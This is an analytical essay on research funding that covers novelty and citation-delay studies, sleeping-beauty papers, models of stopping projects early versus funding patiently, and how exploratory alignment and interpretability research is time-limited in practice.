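Most of these studies rely on patents, which leave out failed attempts and inventions that companies keep secret. A change in the law can also alter how often companies patent without altering what they invent. After the dismissal rulings, for example, companies might have patented more to stop employees from claiming their ideas. Acharya and colleagues checked for this and found that citations per patent also rose, which makes it less likely that companies were just filing more patents on the same inventions.

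Useful but routine patents also get cited, as useful but routine papers do. Cerqueiro and colleagues measured variation in patent quality, which is closer to what the theory is about, although carelessness can also make a company's results vary.

The biggest gap is between these companies and a research group that has nothing to sell. A company's eventual success appears in its sales and share price, so stock options can reward a research director years later without anyone judging the research. A group that studies an abstract problem in computer science may produce only arguments and proofs, with no patents or customers, so its funder has to decide what counts as late success and find a way to reward it.

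Early bad news from such a group is probably also less informative than a start-up's failure to build a prototype. Under Tian and Wang's stopping rule, the group's funder should therefore wait longer before giving up. But the rule assumes that more reports will eventually reveal what the project is worth, and in abstract research a funder could wait many years and still not know.

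## How long does novel research take to be recognised?

A well-cited paper usually collects most of its citations within three to five years, according to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016). Exploratory work seems to take longer. The HHMI investigators took four or five years just to pull ahead of their peers, and studies of novel papers also find a slow start. A review after five years may therefore not show a funder clearly what the money bought.

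### Scoring novelty from a list of references

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined 661,643 research articles published in 2001, across all fields. They looked for papers that cited two journals no paper since 1980 had cited together. Each journal stands for a body of knowledge, so a new pair suggests the researchers combined ideas nobody had combined before.

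Some new pairs are more surprising than others. If other papers often cite both journals alongside the same third journal, the two are probably close in subject. Each new pair therefore scores 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two journals, which measures how alike their patterns of citation were in the previous three years. Suppose papers cited one journal 3, 0 and 5 times alongside three others, and cited a second journal 6, 2 and 3 times alongside the same three. The similarity is

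(3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) / (√34 × √49) = 0.81,

so the new pair adds only 0.19. A pair with no companions in common adds 1. The paper's novelty score is the total for all its new pairs.

One high-scoring paper, from the laboratory of Peter Klein, then an HHMI investigator, identified the direct cellular target of valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 possible pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, including a gene expression journal with a clinical psychiatry journal, and the paper's score was 6.89.

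About 89% of the articles had no new pairs. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it had at least one new pair but a lower score. They counted a new pair only if a later paper reused it within three years. This removes flukes, but also some novel work that nobody followed up, which could make the remaining novel papers look better than novel work as a whole. The results held when they dropped the condition.

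### A slow start, then a lead

Highly novel papers were riskier. After 15 years, they were more likely than similar papers with no new pairs to be in the top tenth of their field by citations, and also more likely to be in the bottom tenth. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher, which raises a 1% chance to about 1.6%, so the great majority of them still didn't reach it.

In the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1%. From the fourth year they were more likely, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers trailed for four years and were not clearly ahead until the ninth. Their eventual lead was small (13% higher odds), and a small lead takes longer to show.

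The late success came from other fields. After 15 years, highly novel papers had nearly twice the odds of ordinary papers of being among the 1% most cited by other fields. Their odds of being among the 1% most cited in their own field were worse than those of ordinary papers for the first seven years, and no better after 15. A panel of specialists who judge work by its reception in their own field might therefore never see anything special in a highly novel paper.

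Highly novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals, with impact factors 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in the current year. Editors who want a high impact factor therefore have a reason to avoid work that is cited late, though researchers may also choose to send their novel papers to less prominent journals. Novel papers in leading journals were still cited slowly at first, so the choice of journal doesn't explain the whole delay.

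In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar delay using research topics instead of journals. They mapped which topics appeared together in 34 million papers, then looked for papers that directly linked two topics previously connected only through a chain of others. The new link closes the chain into a loop, and the missing links between topics across the loop are a gap for later researchers to fill. In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a small mathematical routing problem, which linked molecular biology to a branch of computer science and opened the field of DNA computing.

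Gap-opening papers received 6.1% fewer citations than papers with no new pairs of topics over the first five years, but 31.4% more over twenty.

| Type of paper | Early record | When it pulls ahead | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly novel (Wang and colleagues) | Less likely to be in the top 1% for two years | Year 4 | 57% higher odds of the top 1% after 15 years |
| Moderately novel (Wang and colleagues) | Less likely to be in the top 1% for four years | Year 9 | 13% higher odds of the top 1% after 15 years |
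| Gap-opening (Kedrick and colleagues) | 6% fewer citations after five years | About year 8 | 31% more citations after 20 years |

The early penalty for opening a gap is small. A paper that would otherwise have had 50 citations after five years has 47, and no reviewer would notice the difference. But the reviewer also misses the later advantage. On these figures, early citation counts make the best exploratory work look ordinary rather than bad. A funder that renews only work that looks outstanding would still not renew it.

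Recognition times also vary widely around the averages. Adleman's paper had 253 citations within five years. By contrast, optical coherence tomography, a way of imaging the inside of the eye, took more than a decade to become standard in eye clinics after a 1991 paper introduced it.

### Papers that sleep for decades

Some papers attract almost no attention for many years and then a great deal. Eugene Garfield, who created the first large citation index, called this "delayed recognition" in 1980, and researchers now call such papers "sleeping beauties". According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), Garfield's own work on the subject was also recognised late.

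Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a way to measure the delay. Take the year in which a paper received the most citations, and draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication up to that peak. The "beauty coefficient" B measures how far the paper fell below the line on the way:

B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for every year t from 0 to m,

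where cₜ is the number of citations in year t, m is the peak year, and ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m is the height of the line. Dividing by cₜ means that a shortfall counts for more in years when hardly anyone cited the paper. A paper with steadily rising citations scores zero, as does one that peaks in its first year.

Here is an invented paper that peaks at 24 citations in year 8:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
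|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Height of line | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Added to B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 6.5 | 5 | 0.75 | 0 |

The total is 39.25. Ke and colleagues date a paper's awakening to the year when it is furthest below the line, which here is year 6. The paper had 2 citations by the end of year 3 and 44 by the end of year 8.

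Among the 22 million papers they studied, about 1 in 100 had a score of at least 33, and 1 in 1,000 had a score above about 90. So slightly fewer than one paper in a hundred has a delay like the one in the example. Delays varied continuously, with no natural break between sleeping beauties and other papers.

Older studies made delayed recognition look much rarer because they set strict cutoffs. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an estimate by Glänzel and Garfield that only 1.3 papers in 10,000 are neglected at first and highly cited later. Results based on fixed cutoffs can also change as databases grow. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* reports that some papers that had once met a fixed-cutoff definition of delayed recognition no longer did.

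The extreme cases were often recognised only after someone found a use for them. Two chemists published a recipe for graphite oxide in 1958, but its citations rose sharply only around 2007, when many laboratories wanted it for making graphene. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

### Reviewing at three years or at ten

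A review after three years of funding covers even less of a paper's citation record than a three-year citation window, because the project first has to produce the paper. If that takes two years, the paper is one year old at the three-year review and eight years old at the ten-year review. Novel papers of every kind are at a citation disadvantage after one year. By the eighth year, highly novel papers are well ahead and gap-opening papers are just catching up, while moderately novel ones need another year to do so. A seven-year term like HHMI's current one would be long enough for citations to favour highly novel work, but not the other two kinds.

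The famous sleeping beauties are a poor argument for ten-year grants. A reviewer in 1968 would have had no more reason than one in 1961 to expect much from the graphite oxide recipe. The moderate delays that Wang and Kedrick find are better evidence, because in those cases a reviewer who waits a few more years can see more of the work's recognition.

An early review is probably hardest on small, young teams. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) measures how far papers displace the work they build on. It avoids five-year citation windows because these scores can take more than ten years to settle and short windows underrate small teams. The gap-opening papers had 2.3 authors on average, who had published their first papers about five years earlier. Researchers at that stage have few older papers to show a reviewer while their new work gains recognition.

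Waiting may not correct every bias in citation counts. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to sort 15,322 *Nature Communications* articles by whether they were new in theory, method or results. Papers with only new results received more citations than papers that were new in all three ways. Perhaps other scientists find a new result easier to use than a new way of thinking, though the papers with only new results may have been better.

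A rule based on early citations also changes what researchers propose. Suppose a funder renews a grant only if it has led to a highly cited paper. A familiar project has a 50% chance of producing one by year three, and that chance doesn't rise later. A novel project has a 30% chance by year three and a 60% chance by year ten. A researcher who needs the grant to keep a laboratory open will propose the familiar project if the review is at year three and the novel one if it is at year ten. Under the three-year rule, the funder may receive so few novel proposals that it rarely stops a novel project, so its records will show few false kills.

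Wang and colleagues expect reliance on early citations to discourage novel work, but they studied published papers, not researchers' choices. The lemonade-stand experiment provides more direct evidence. Its participants explored less when poor early profits could end the game.

### Most neglected papers stay neglected

A funder can't treat a lack of citations as a sign of hidden merit. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan, who coined the term "sleeping beauty" for papers recognised late, reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of recognition falls steeply the longer it has been neglected. By Glänzel and Garfield's strict estimate, 1.3 in 10,000 papers are neglected at first and later become highly cited. Even if only a tenth of all papers were neglected at first, just one in about 770 of those would later become highly cited.

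The studies of novelty also leave out projects that never produced a paper. Exploratory projects probably fail this way more often than familiar ones, so the citation figures likely understate the risk of novel research.

### Do novelty scores measure novelty?

Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, compared the scores with biomedical experts' opinions of 23,206 papers, which the experts had recommended on the website F1000Prime and tagged with labels such as "new finding" or "confirmation". If a score measures novelty, papers with high scores should have more "new finding" tags, but papers that scored high on the Wang measure had slightly fewer. Uzzi and colleagues' older measure, which scores how unusual a pair of journals is instead of whether it is new, did better, especially at identifying papers that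 suggested new drug targets.

This test is weaker evidence against the Wang measure than it looks. The lowest Wang score that Bornmann and colleagues report is about −153, but the formula can't produce a negative number, so they may have miscalculated. The experts also gave the "new finding" tag to 70% of the papers, so the tag does little to separate novel work from ordinary work.

In another comparison with expert tags, *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) found that a score based on a paper's text agreed with the experts better than the older Uzzi score did.

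Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested ten automated novelty-scoring systems on AI papers. They checked, for example, whether a paper's score fell when they added a copy of it to the earlier work. No system did well on all the tests.

Liu and Zhai also found that experts' ratings of novelty are hard to separate from their ratings of quality. They took the papers that reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, agreed were most or least novel. Which of the two groups a paper was in correctly predicted whether it had been accepted or rejected at least 93% of the time. One automated system's novelty ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings, and the correlation was still 0.68 when Liu and Zhai gave the system a summary of the earlier work relevant to a different paper. The system therefore can't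 have been judging novelty by comparing each paper with what came before it.

These disputes make the size of the delay uncertain, but not its existence, because the Wang and Kedrick measures use different information and both show a slow start followed by greater impact. Using either as a target would be a mistake. If funders rewarded a high Wang score, for example, researchers could raise theirs by citing a few unlikely journals.

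### Reading the work instead

Reviewers can judge a paper by reading it, without waiting for citations. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied submissions to 49 journals and found that manuscripts with more unusual combinations of references were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers had been similarly enthusiastic. An earlier version of the paper covered two life-science journals. At the leading one, the acceptance rate was 18.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of submissions than for the least novel fifth. The middle-ranking journal showed no clear preference for novelty.

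This seems to conflict with Wang's finding that novel papers appear in less prominent journals. The two studies measured novelty differently, but many researchers may also never send their most novel work to the leading journals, and Teplitskiy could study only what those journals received.

The manuscripts were also largely finished, and in the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022), Teplitskiy cautioned that novel ideas may still fare badly at earlier stages. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) provides some evidence that they do. In its experiment with medical grant proposals, evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel ones. So experts seem to like novel work once they can see that it succeeded, but mark it down while it is only a plan. Most exploratory projects are somewhere in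 between at a three-year review, and expert reading should help most with those that already have a result to read.

Some funders hope that software can help. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* (Anajama, 2026) describes a contest in which 30 teams built tools to detect novelty in research. Its hosts included the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and a unit of UKRI, Britain's main public research funder. The winning team, from the Jülich research centre in Germany, received £300,000 for a system that reads a paper, reconstructs the state of research and scores what the paper adds (*AI identifies scientific novelty*, 2026). Liu and Zhai note that the contest relied on human novelty scores, which may have the same problem as those at ICLR. Funders might not mind a tool that mixes novelty with quality, since they want both. But even a perfect novelty score would do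 little to predict whether a project will succeed.

### How quickly does machine learning recognise new work?

Machine-learning researchers cite recent work heavily. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields and found that the average age of work cited in the AI subfields fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. In natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) found that about 62% of cited papers were from the previous five years and 17% were more than ten years old.

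Nguyen and Eger think this simply reflects how fast these fields produce new knowledge. Singh and colleagues worry that researchers are forgetting useful older work. A growing field has more recent papers to cite, but Wahle, Ruas and colleagues concluded in *Citation Amnesia* (2024) that growth in publishing doesn't directly explain the trend.

A useful machine-learning paper is probably noticed sooner than a useful biology paper, which makes an early review somewhat safer. Kedrick and colleagues found that researchers fill gaps faster in fast-moving fields such as computer science. The 1993 paper introducing the Penn Treebank, a large collection of text with its grammar marked up, had 280 citations within five years. But researchers who rarely look back more than ten years may also be less likely to rediscover something their field missed.

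These figures show the age of the papers that researchers cite, not how long a good paper takes to be recognised. A late rise in citations does not necessarily mean late recognition either. By Ke's measure, citations to Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early neural network, began to surge in 2001, although the paper was already famous in the 1960s.

There seems to be no comparable study of alignment papers. Papers that offer a new training method or test may catch on as quickly as other machine-learning papers, because other researchers can try the idea within weeks. A mathematical account of when to trust a highly capable system has fewer immediate users and may not be cited until someone builds a system that needs it.

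## When does stopping projects early find more breakthroughs?

A funder that gives slow work more time to prove itself has less money for new projects, and may also pick different ones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) make what is probably the strongest theoretical argument against patience in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*. They accept that people try bolder things when their funder tolerates failure, but argue that a funder that has promised not to stop a project will be choosier about what it starts and will turn down the most radical ideas.

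### What the freedom to stop is worth

The argument for stopping projects early rests on the abandonment option, the value to a funder of being free to stop paying once bad news arrives. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, imagine a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. The expected payoff is only $10 million, so nobody should commit the full $11 million upfront.

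Now suppose an experiment can show whether the idea is worth pursuing. One time in ten the result is good, which raises the chance of success to 10%. Otherwise the experiment shows that the idea can't work, and the investor drops it. After a good result, spending $11 million brings an expected $100 million, a gain of $89 million. The experiment is therefore worth 10% of $89 million, or $8.9 million, and the investor should run it if it costs less than that.

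An investor who had promised to spend the $11 million whatever the experiment showed would learn the same thing but couldn't act on it. The project would be a losing bet again, so the investor would turn it down.

Cheaper experiments make more ambitious projects affordable. If the experiment costs $5.5 million instead of $8.9 million, the plan can break even with a main investment of up to $45 million.

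Investors seem to need a second look. At one successful American venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups had a correlation of only 0.1 with how the start-ups eventually did. Nearly 60% of the firm's investments lost money.

Some evidence also suggests that cheap tests make investors bolder. Industry observers reported that the cost of some first experiments had fallen from $5 million to under $50,000, largely because young companies could rent computing power from Amazon instead of buying their own machines. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that in the industries that benefited, venture capitalists began backing founders who were younger and less likely to have started a company before. An unknown founder is a much better investment when the investor can test the idea cheaply.

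### Why a patient investor may refuse radical projects

In the 2013 model, a project has two stages. Investors pay for the first and get good or bad news. After bad news, the second stage is worth less than it costs. Some investors then stop, but others have built a reputation for standing by founders and would lose so much by stopping that they carry on.

Founders dislike early closure, so they will give a tolerant investor a larger share of the company. But the investor also needs a larger share to cover the money it expects to lose on projects it should have stopped. *Innovation Policies* (2012, revised 2017), another version of the paper, calls this larger share the price of failure tolerance. For some projects, the founders can't give up a large enough share.

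Suppose the first stage costs $1 million, the second costs $4 million, the chance of good news is 40%, and early closure is as bad for the founder as losing $1 million. The table shows how much is left for the investor and founder to divide, in millions of dollars, ignoring interest and anything the founder could earn elsewhere.

| | Steady project | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value after good news | 7.5 | 12 |
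| Expected value after bad news | 3.5 | 0 |
| Left to divide if the investor never stops | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Left to divide if the investor stops after bad news | −0.2 | 1.6 |

Continuing the steady project after bad news loses $0.5 million, which is less than the harm to the founder from closure, so only the tolerant investor can fund it. Continuing the long shot loses $4 million, which is more than that harm, so only the strict investor can fund it. The strict investor has the advantage whenever the loss from continuing is greater than the harm to the founder from closure.

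The strict investor, who pays for the second stage only after good news, can also start more projects. With $100 million, that investor can expect to back about 38 projects like these, while one who always pays for both stages can back 20.

Both kinds of investor can profit in the same market. But if most founders are very afraid of failure, every investor may find it more profitable to promise tolerance. Then nobody funds the long shots, even for a founder who would accept the risk. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think this may explain why they see so few radical innovations from Europe and Japan, and they note that Skype's European founders got their early money from American venture capitalists. Skype is only one company, and America also has more venture capital, so the example is weak evidence for a claim about Europe and Japan.

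The same reasoning applies to choosing people. Chicago's doctoral programme in economics had a reputation for dropping many students after their general exams, while MIT's graduated most of those it admitted. The economists predict that Chicago would take more unconventional applicants because it could drop those who did poorly, though they offer no admissions data. HHMI's behaviour fits the prediction, since it reserved its long support for scientists who had already proved themselves. A funder that was as patient with unknown 28-year-olds would make more expensive mistakes.

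### How far the argument carries over to research

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call a project more experimental, or more radical, when its first stage reveals more about its value. A risky project may not be experimental in this sense. A mathematician attacking a famous problem may have a tiny chance of success, but if promising and hopeless attempts look much the same after a year, the freedom to stop is worth little. In their model, strict funders have an advantage with long shots that are quick to test, but not with those whose prospects stay unclear for years, as is probably true of much exploratory research.

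The model is also about investors who need to make money. According to the paper, many great innovations came from universities and government laboratories, which tolerate failure and don't need each project to make a profit. A foundation doesn't need a profit either, but with a fixed budget, continuing a weak project leaves less money for others.

A strict funder also has more reason to pay for a first stage that reveals more about a project, because that extra spending is wasted if the funder will continue anyway. But a strict funder may take this too far. Once the deal is done, it gains from pushing the work towards an all-or-nothing test, even if this causes too many closures, because it doesn't bear the founder's losses after closure.

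The early evidence was mixed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cited two studies as initial support, including one by Cerqueiro and colleagues on American bankruptcy law. That study fits the claim that leniency can cut off funding for experiments. But *Personal Bankruptcy Law and Innovation around the World* later reported contrary evidence from reforms in other countries.

*The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Firm Founding on Innovation* (Ewens and Fons-Rosen, 2013) compared more than 1,110 inventors who left an employer to found a company with co-inventors who stayed. The founders' patents drew less on their own earlier work and received more citations from others. If large companies are slow to close projects and so avoid radical ones, inventors with radical ideas should do better after leaving. But inventors may also leave when they have had their best idea, and the comparison doesn't measure how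 tolerant of failure the old employers or new investors were.

### Starting many projects and dropping most

Eeva Vilkkumaa and her colleagues studied a problem closer to that of a research agency. The agency has a budget and a pile of proposals, and it must decide how many projects to start and how many to drop, given that it can review them partway through.

According to *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (2015), an agency that wants the most exceptional projects should start a large number and later abandon a high proportion of them. If it wants the most value on average, it should instead choose a small set at the start and give them long-term funding. The two aims conflict most when early evaluations are very uncertain but become accurate soon after work begins.

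In *Lectio Praecursoria*, the talk that opened the thesis defence, Vilkkumaa (2014) explained why a careful agency misses exceptional projects. When a project's score is unreliable, the agency should move its estimate towards the average for similar projects. A project that is hard to judge will therefore look mediocre at best, and exceptional projects are often hard to judge.

Some numbers from Parkkali (2024), in *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, a master's thesis that extends the model, show how strong this effect can be. Ordinary-sized projects have an average value of 20, with a standard deviation of 3. The errors in first scores have a standard deviation of 7. If a project scores 34, the best estimate of its value is

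(3² × 34 + 7² × 20) / (3² + 7²) = 22.2.

The excellent score barely changes the estimate. Parkkali counts an ordinary-sized project as exceptional if it is in the top 2%, which here means a value above about 26.2. This project has only a 7% chance of being exceptional. By the midpoint, the standard deviation of the errors has fallen to 1.75. If the project now scores 28, the estimate rises to 26.3 and the chance that it is exceptional rises to about 55%. An agency that had to commit all its money at the start would have to decide without this second score.

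In Parkkali's simulations, though, the freedom to abandon projects increased the number of exceptional ones by at most about 10%. An agency that wanted to be almost certain of reaching its target for total value gained nothing from this freedom. One fairly typical policy started about 20% more projects than the best low-risk policy and completed about 20% fewer. It produced 10% more exceptional projects, but it raised the chance of missing the value target from 1% to 4%.

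The gain was small partly because the review came halfway through, when the agency had already spent half the cost of each project it dropped. The extra projects had also looked less promising at the start. When Parkkali gave the agency a larger budget, it generally experimented less, because any extra projects would have been even less promising.

In another version of the model, Parkkali made the first scores noisier and let the agency choose when to hold the review. Cautious agencies reviewed after the first of the four periods, which cost less but was less accurate. Agencies willing to take more risk waited for a second period and dropped more projects. So even in the early-kill model, the earliest review isn't always the best choice.

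Vilkkumaa gives Capecchi's gene targeting as an example of a project that hardly anyone believed in. A funder that started many projects would have been more likely to include it. But Capecchi took about four years to show that the method was feasible, and a reviewer might well have stopped it after one.

Outside the models, Parkkali cites a study of 1,500 German companies by Klingebiel and Rammer, which found that starting a broad set of projects was particularly useful when the outlook was uncertain and the company could drop some later. Companies choose their own policies, so good management may explain both the policy and the results. Goldstein and Kearney studied ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research and manages its projects unusually closely. They found that the power to cut, extend or end projects was most valuable when projects were doing badly. This is good evidence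 that a public funder can limit its losses this way, but weaker evidence that it gets more breakthroughs.

### How accurate does the review have to be?

A simpler example shows how much the result depends on the reviewer. Suppose a funder can pay for 12 project-years. Each project takes 4 years, and 10% of projects would produce a breakthrough if completed. A funder that completes every project it starts will finish three and can expect 0.3 breakthroughs.

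An early-kill funder reviews every project after one year. The reviewer wrongly passes 20% of the projects that will fail, and recognises some fraction s of those that will succeed. Each project costs one year, plus three more if it passes, so its average cost in years is

1 + 3 × (0.1 × s + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1.54 + 0.3s.

Dividing 12 by this cost gives the number of projects the funder can start. A fraction 0.1 × s of those become completed breakthroughs, so the expected number of breakthroughs is 1.2s / (1.54 + 0.3s).

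| Future successes the reviewer recognises | Projects the funder starts | Expected breakthroughs | Expected false kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 42% | 7.2 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 7.4 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

Early stopping doubles the number of breakthroughs when the reviewer is very good, but finds fewer than patience does when the reviewer is poor, even though it lets the funder start more than twice as many projects. The two policies find the same number when the reviewer recognises about 42% of future successes.

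To break even, a reviewer who passes 20% of future failures has to pass 42% of future successes, about twice the rate. A coin toss would pass half the successes, but it would also pass half the failures. If the review carried no information and passed 20% of all projects, the funder would expect 0.15 breakthroughs, half as many as under patience, because so much of the money would go on the first years of projects that were then stopped.

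Even when early stopping is the better policy, the funder should also expect to stop some projects that would have succeeded. If a reviewer recognises 60% of successes, the funder loses two breakthroughs for every three it completes, but still finds more than it would without early stopping.

If the review comes after two years instead of one, the reviewer has to recognise about 62% of successes to match the patient funder. A two-year review that recognised 90% would yield 0.43 breakthroughs, about the same as a one-year review that recognised 61%, so the extra year is worth its cost only if it makes the reviewer much better at recognising successes.

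The reviewers' expertise also matters. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) found that reviewers' ability to predict how funded proposals would turn out depended on their expertise in the proposal's subject. The study measured results mainly by publications and citations, so the finding may not hold for breakthroughs. A reviewer after one year would at least have some work to look at, but early reviews tend to undervalue novel work, and here reviewers need to be accurate about the rare successes.

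### What if researchers change their proposals?

So far we have assumed that 10% of projects would succeed whichever policy the funder chose. José Luis Ricón objects on Nintil to the same assumption in Vilkkumaa's model. Researchers devise projects that they expect someone to fund, so the pool of projects depends on what funders do. If researchers propose breakthrough projects only when they are confident of having plenty of time, nobody will propose them to a funder that starts many projects and stops most of them.

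In the example, suppose the threat of review makes researchers propose safer projects, only 5% of which would lead to a breakthrough. More of these projects may produce something publishable, but the example counts only breakthroughs. With the 90% reviewer, the expected number of breakthroughs falls from 0.60 to about 0.32, only slightly more than with patience. With the 60% reviewer, it falls from 0.42 to 0.22, which is fewer than with patience.

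Nobody knows how strongly scientists would respond. The lemonade-stand experiment suggests that a large response is possible, but a funder can't use it to predict whether the fall would be from 10% to 5% or from 10% to 9%.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model doesn't address Ricón's argument either. Ricón expects researchers to switch to safer projects, which founders in the model can't do. They dislike having a project shut down, but each has only one and can only decide whether to start it.

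Their model does suggest one reason the response might weaken over time. Other people will assume that a stopped project was a disgrace if funders rarely stop projects, but they can infer little about the researcher if funders stop most of them. A scientist who can replace a lost grant within a month has less reason to play safe than one whose laboratory depends on a single renewal. These effects would help an established early-kill programme more than a new one, because the first people a new programme stopped would still have to explain themselves to employers who weren't used to it.

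The patient funder's pool may also change. If Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf are right, a funder that has promised four years will prefer proposals that look safe. If that caution cut its success rate from 10% to 7%, its three projects would yield 0.21 breakthroughs instead of 0.3. This effect would change which proposals funders accept, while Ricón worries about which ones researchers will submit. Both effects are plausible, and no study seems to measure them together.

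### When each policy wins

The example gives a rough way to combine a reviewer's accuracy with the effect of review on incentives, assuming that the patient funder keeps its 10% success rate. If the reviewer recognises 90% of future successes, stopping early finds more breakthroughs unless the threat of review cuts the success rate among proposals to below 4.7%. If the reviewer recognises 60%, that threshold rises to 7%. At 42%, it reaches 10%, so any drop in the success rate means that stopping early finds fewer breakthroughs.

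Early stopping therefore suits work in which a cheap first step reveals a lot, such as building a prototype or running a first trial of a drug. It also requires a good supply of promising ideas and enough money to continue the ones that pass. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that investors become less willing to fund novel companies when they fear that later funding won't be available. If a research funder starts 50 small projects but can afford to continue only two, it has paid for information it can't use.

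Letting projects run finds more breakthroughs than stopping them early when good and bad projects look alike at the time of the review, or when most of the cost comes before anyone can tell them apart. It also finds more when the researchers with the best ideas have safer work to fall back on, because a strict review is most likely to push those researchers into the safer work.

A funder that wants reliable value more than rare breakthroughs may not need early stopping either. In Vilkkumaa's model, such a funder does better by choosing projects carefully at the start and then letting them finish.

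For exploratory alignment research, accurate review is probably the hardest condition to meet, since experts often disagree about whether a new agenda is promising. Some parts of an agenda may still be quick to test. For example, a method for reading a model's aims might depend on a certain pattern in the model's internal computations. If a few months of experiments showed that the pattern wasn't there, a funder could stop that project early and keep funding the researcher's more theoretical work.

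## How is exploratory alignment research stopped or continued today?

If part of an agenda is quick to test, it makes sense to test that part first. *Research as a stochastic decision process*, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018), turns this idea into a general method for uncertain projects. Researchers tend to start with the easy parts because they know how to do them. Then they reach a hard part, find it can't be done, and have to throw away most of their earlier work. Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever reveals the most, per hour of work, about whether the project will fail.

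Suppose a researcher wants to build a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and flags lies. The project has three parts, all of which have to work.

| Part | Weeks | Chance of success | Chance of failure divided by weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a large set of transcripts | 8 | 90% | 1.25% |
| Make the tool run on a large model | 12 | 60% | 3.3% |
| Check on a few examples whether lies look different from honest mistakes | 2 | 50% | 25% |

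The researcher spends an average of 19.9 weeks on a project before finishing or hitting a failure when working down the table, and 10.4 weeks when working up from the bottom. All three parts succeed 27% of the time in either order, so working from the bottom up lets the researcher attempt nearly twice as many projects in the same time.

The last column gives the best order when a failure shows only at the end of a part. If a failure can show at any moment, Steinhardt instead ranks the parts by −ln(p)/T, where p is the chance of success and T is the time needed. The two rules can give different orders. Steinhardt compares a half-hour task that succeeds 90% of the time with a four-hour task that succeeds 40% of the time. The short task comes first under the first rule, and the long one comes first by a small margin under the second. This probably matters little in practice, because the probabilities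 are guesses.

Steinhardt also suggests building a rough version of a system in which one component is faked, for example by giving it the correct answers. If the system still fails, there is no point in spending months on a real version of that component. Before working this way, he had made little progress for more than a year. Afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also helped.

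Steinhardt's approach is a form of early stopping, but it sets a high standard for giving up. He considers a failed experiment weak evidence, because it may have covered only 0.1% of the ways to carry out the idea. Feeling discouraged isn't enough reason to stop either, so he looks for an argument that the whole approach is doomed. When he can't find one, he often becomes more optimistic. He stops early partly to free up time for ideas that will probably fail.

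### Two weeks to find something

Neel Nanda (not the Nanda of Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf) and his colleagues at Google DeepMind use a stricter rule. They work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), they advise researchers to set a time limit on exploration and follow their curiosity until the time is up. They aim for two weeks in their own work.

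Every few days they stop to ask what they have found and whether they are stuck on an unproductive tangent. When the time set aside for exploration is up, they look for a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards something that matters for future models. The test can be as simple as predicting that a certain change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user, then checking. A researcher who can't find a proxy task should move on, or set one final time limit and stop when it expires. They suggest discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

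Steinhardt drops an idea only when he has a good argument against it, whereas Nanda's team drops an idea unless it has shown some promise. The second rule saves more time but presumably leads researchers to drop more good ideas. But researchers on the team can treat the time limit as a check-in, try a different approach to the same problem, or allow longer for slow work such as designing new kinds of model.

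Early reviews can also miss more future successes and still break even. On the assumptions of the earlier example, a review two weeks into a year-long project breaks even if reviewers recognise 23% of future successes, compared with 42% for a review a quarter of the way through. But a researcher may have learned almost nothing in two weeks.

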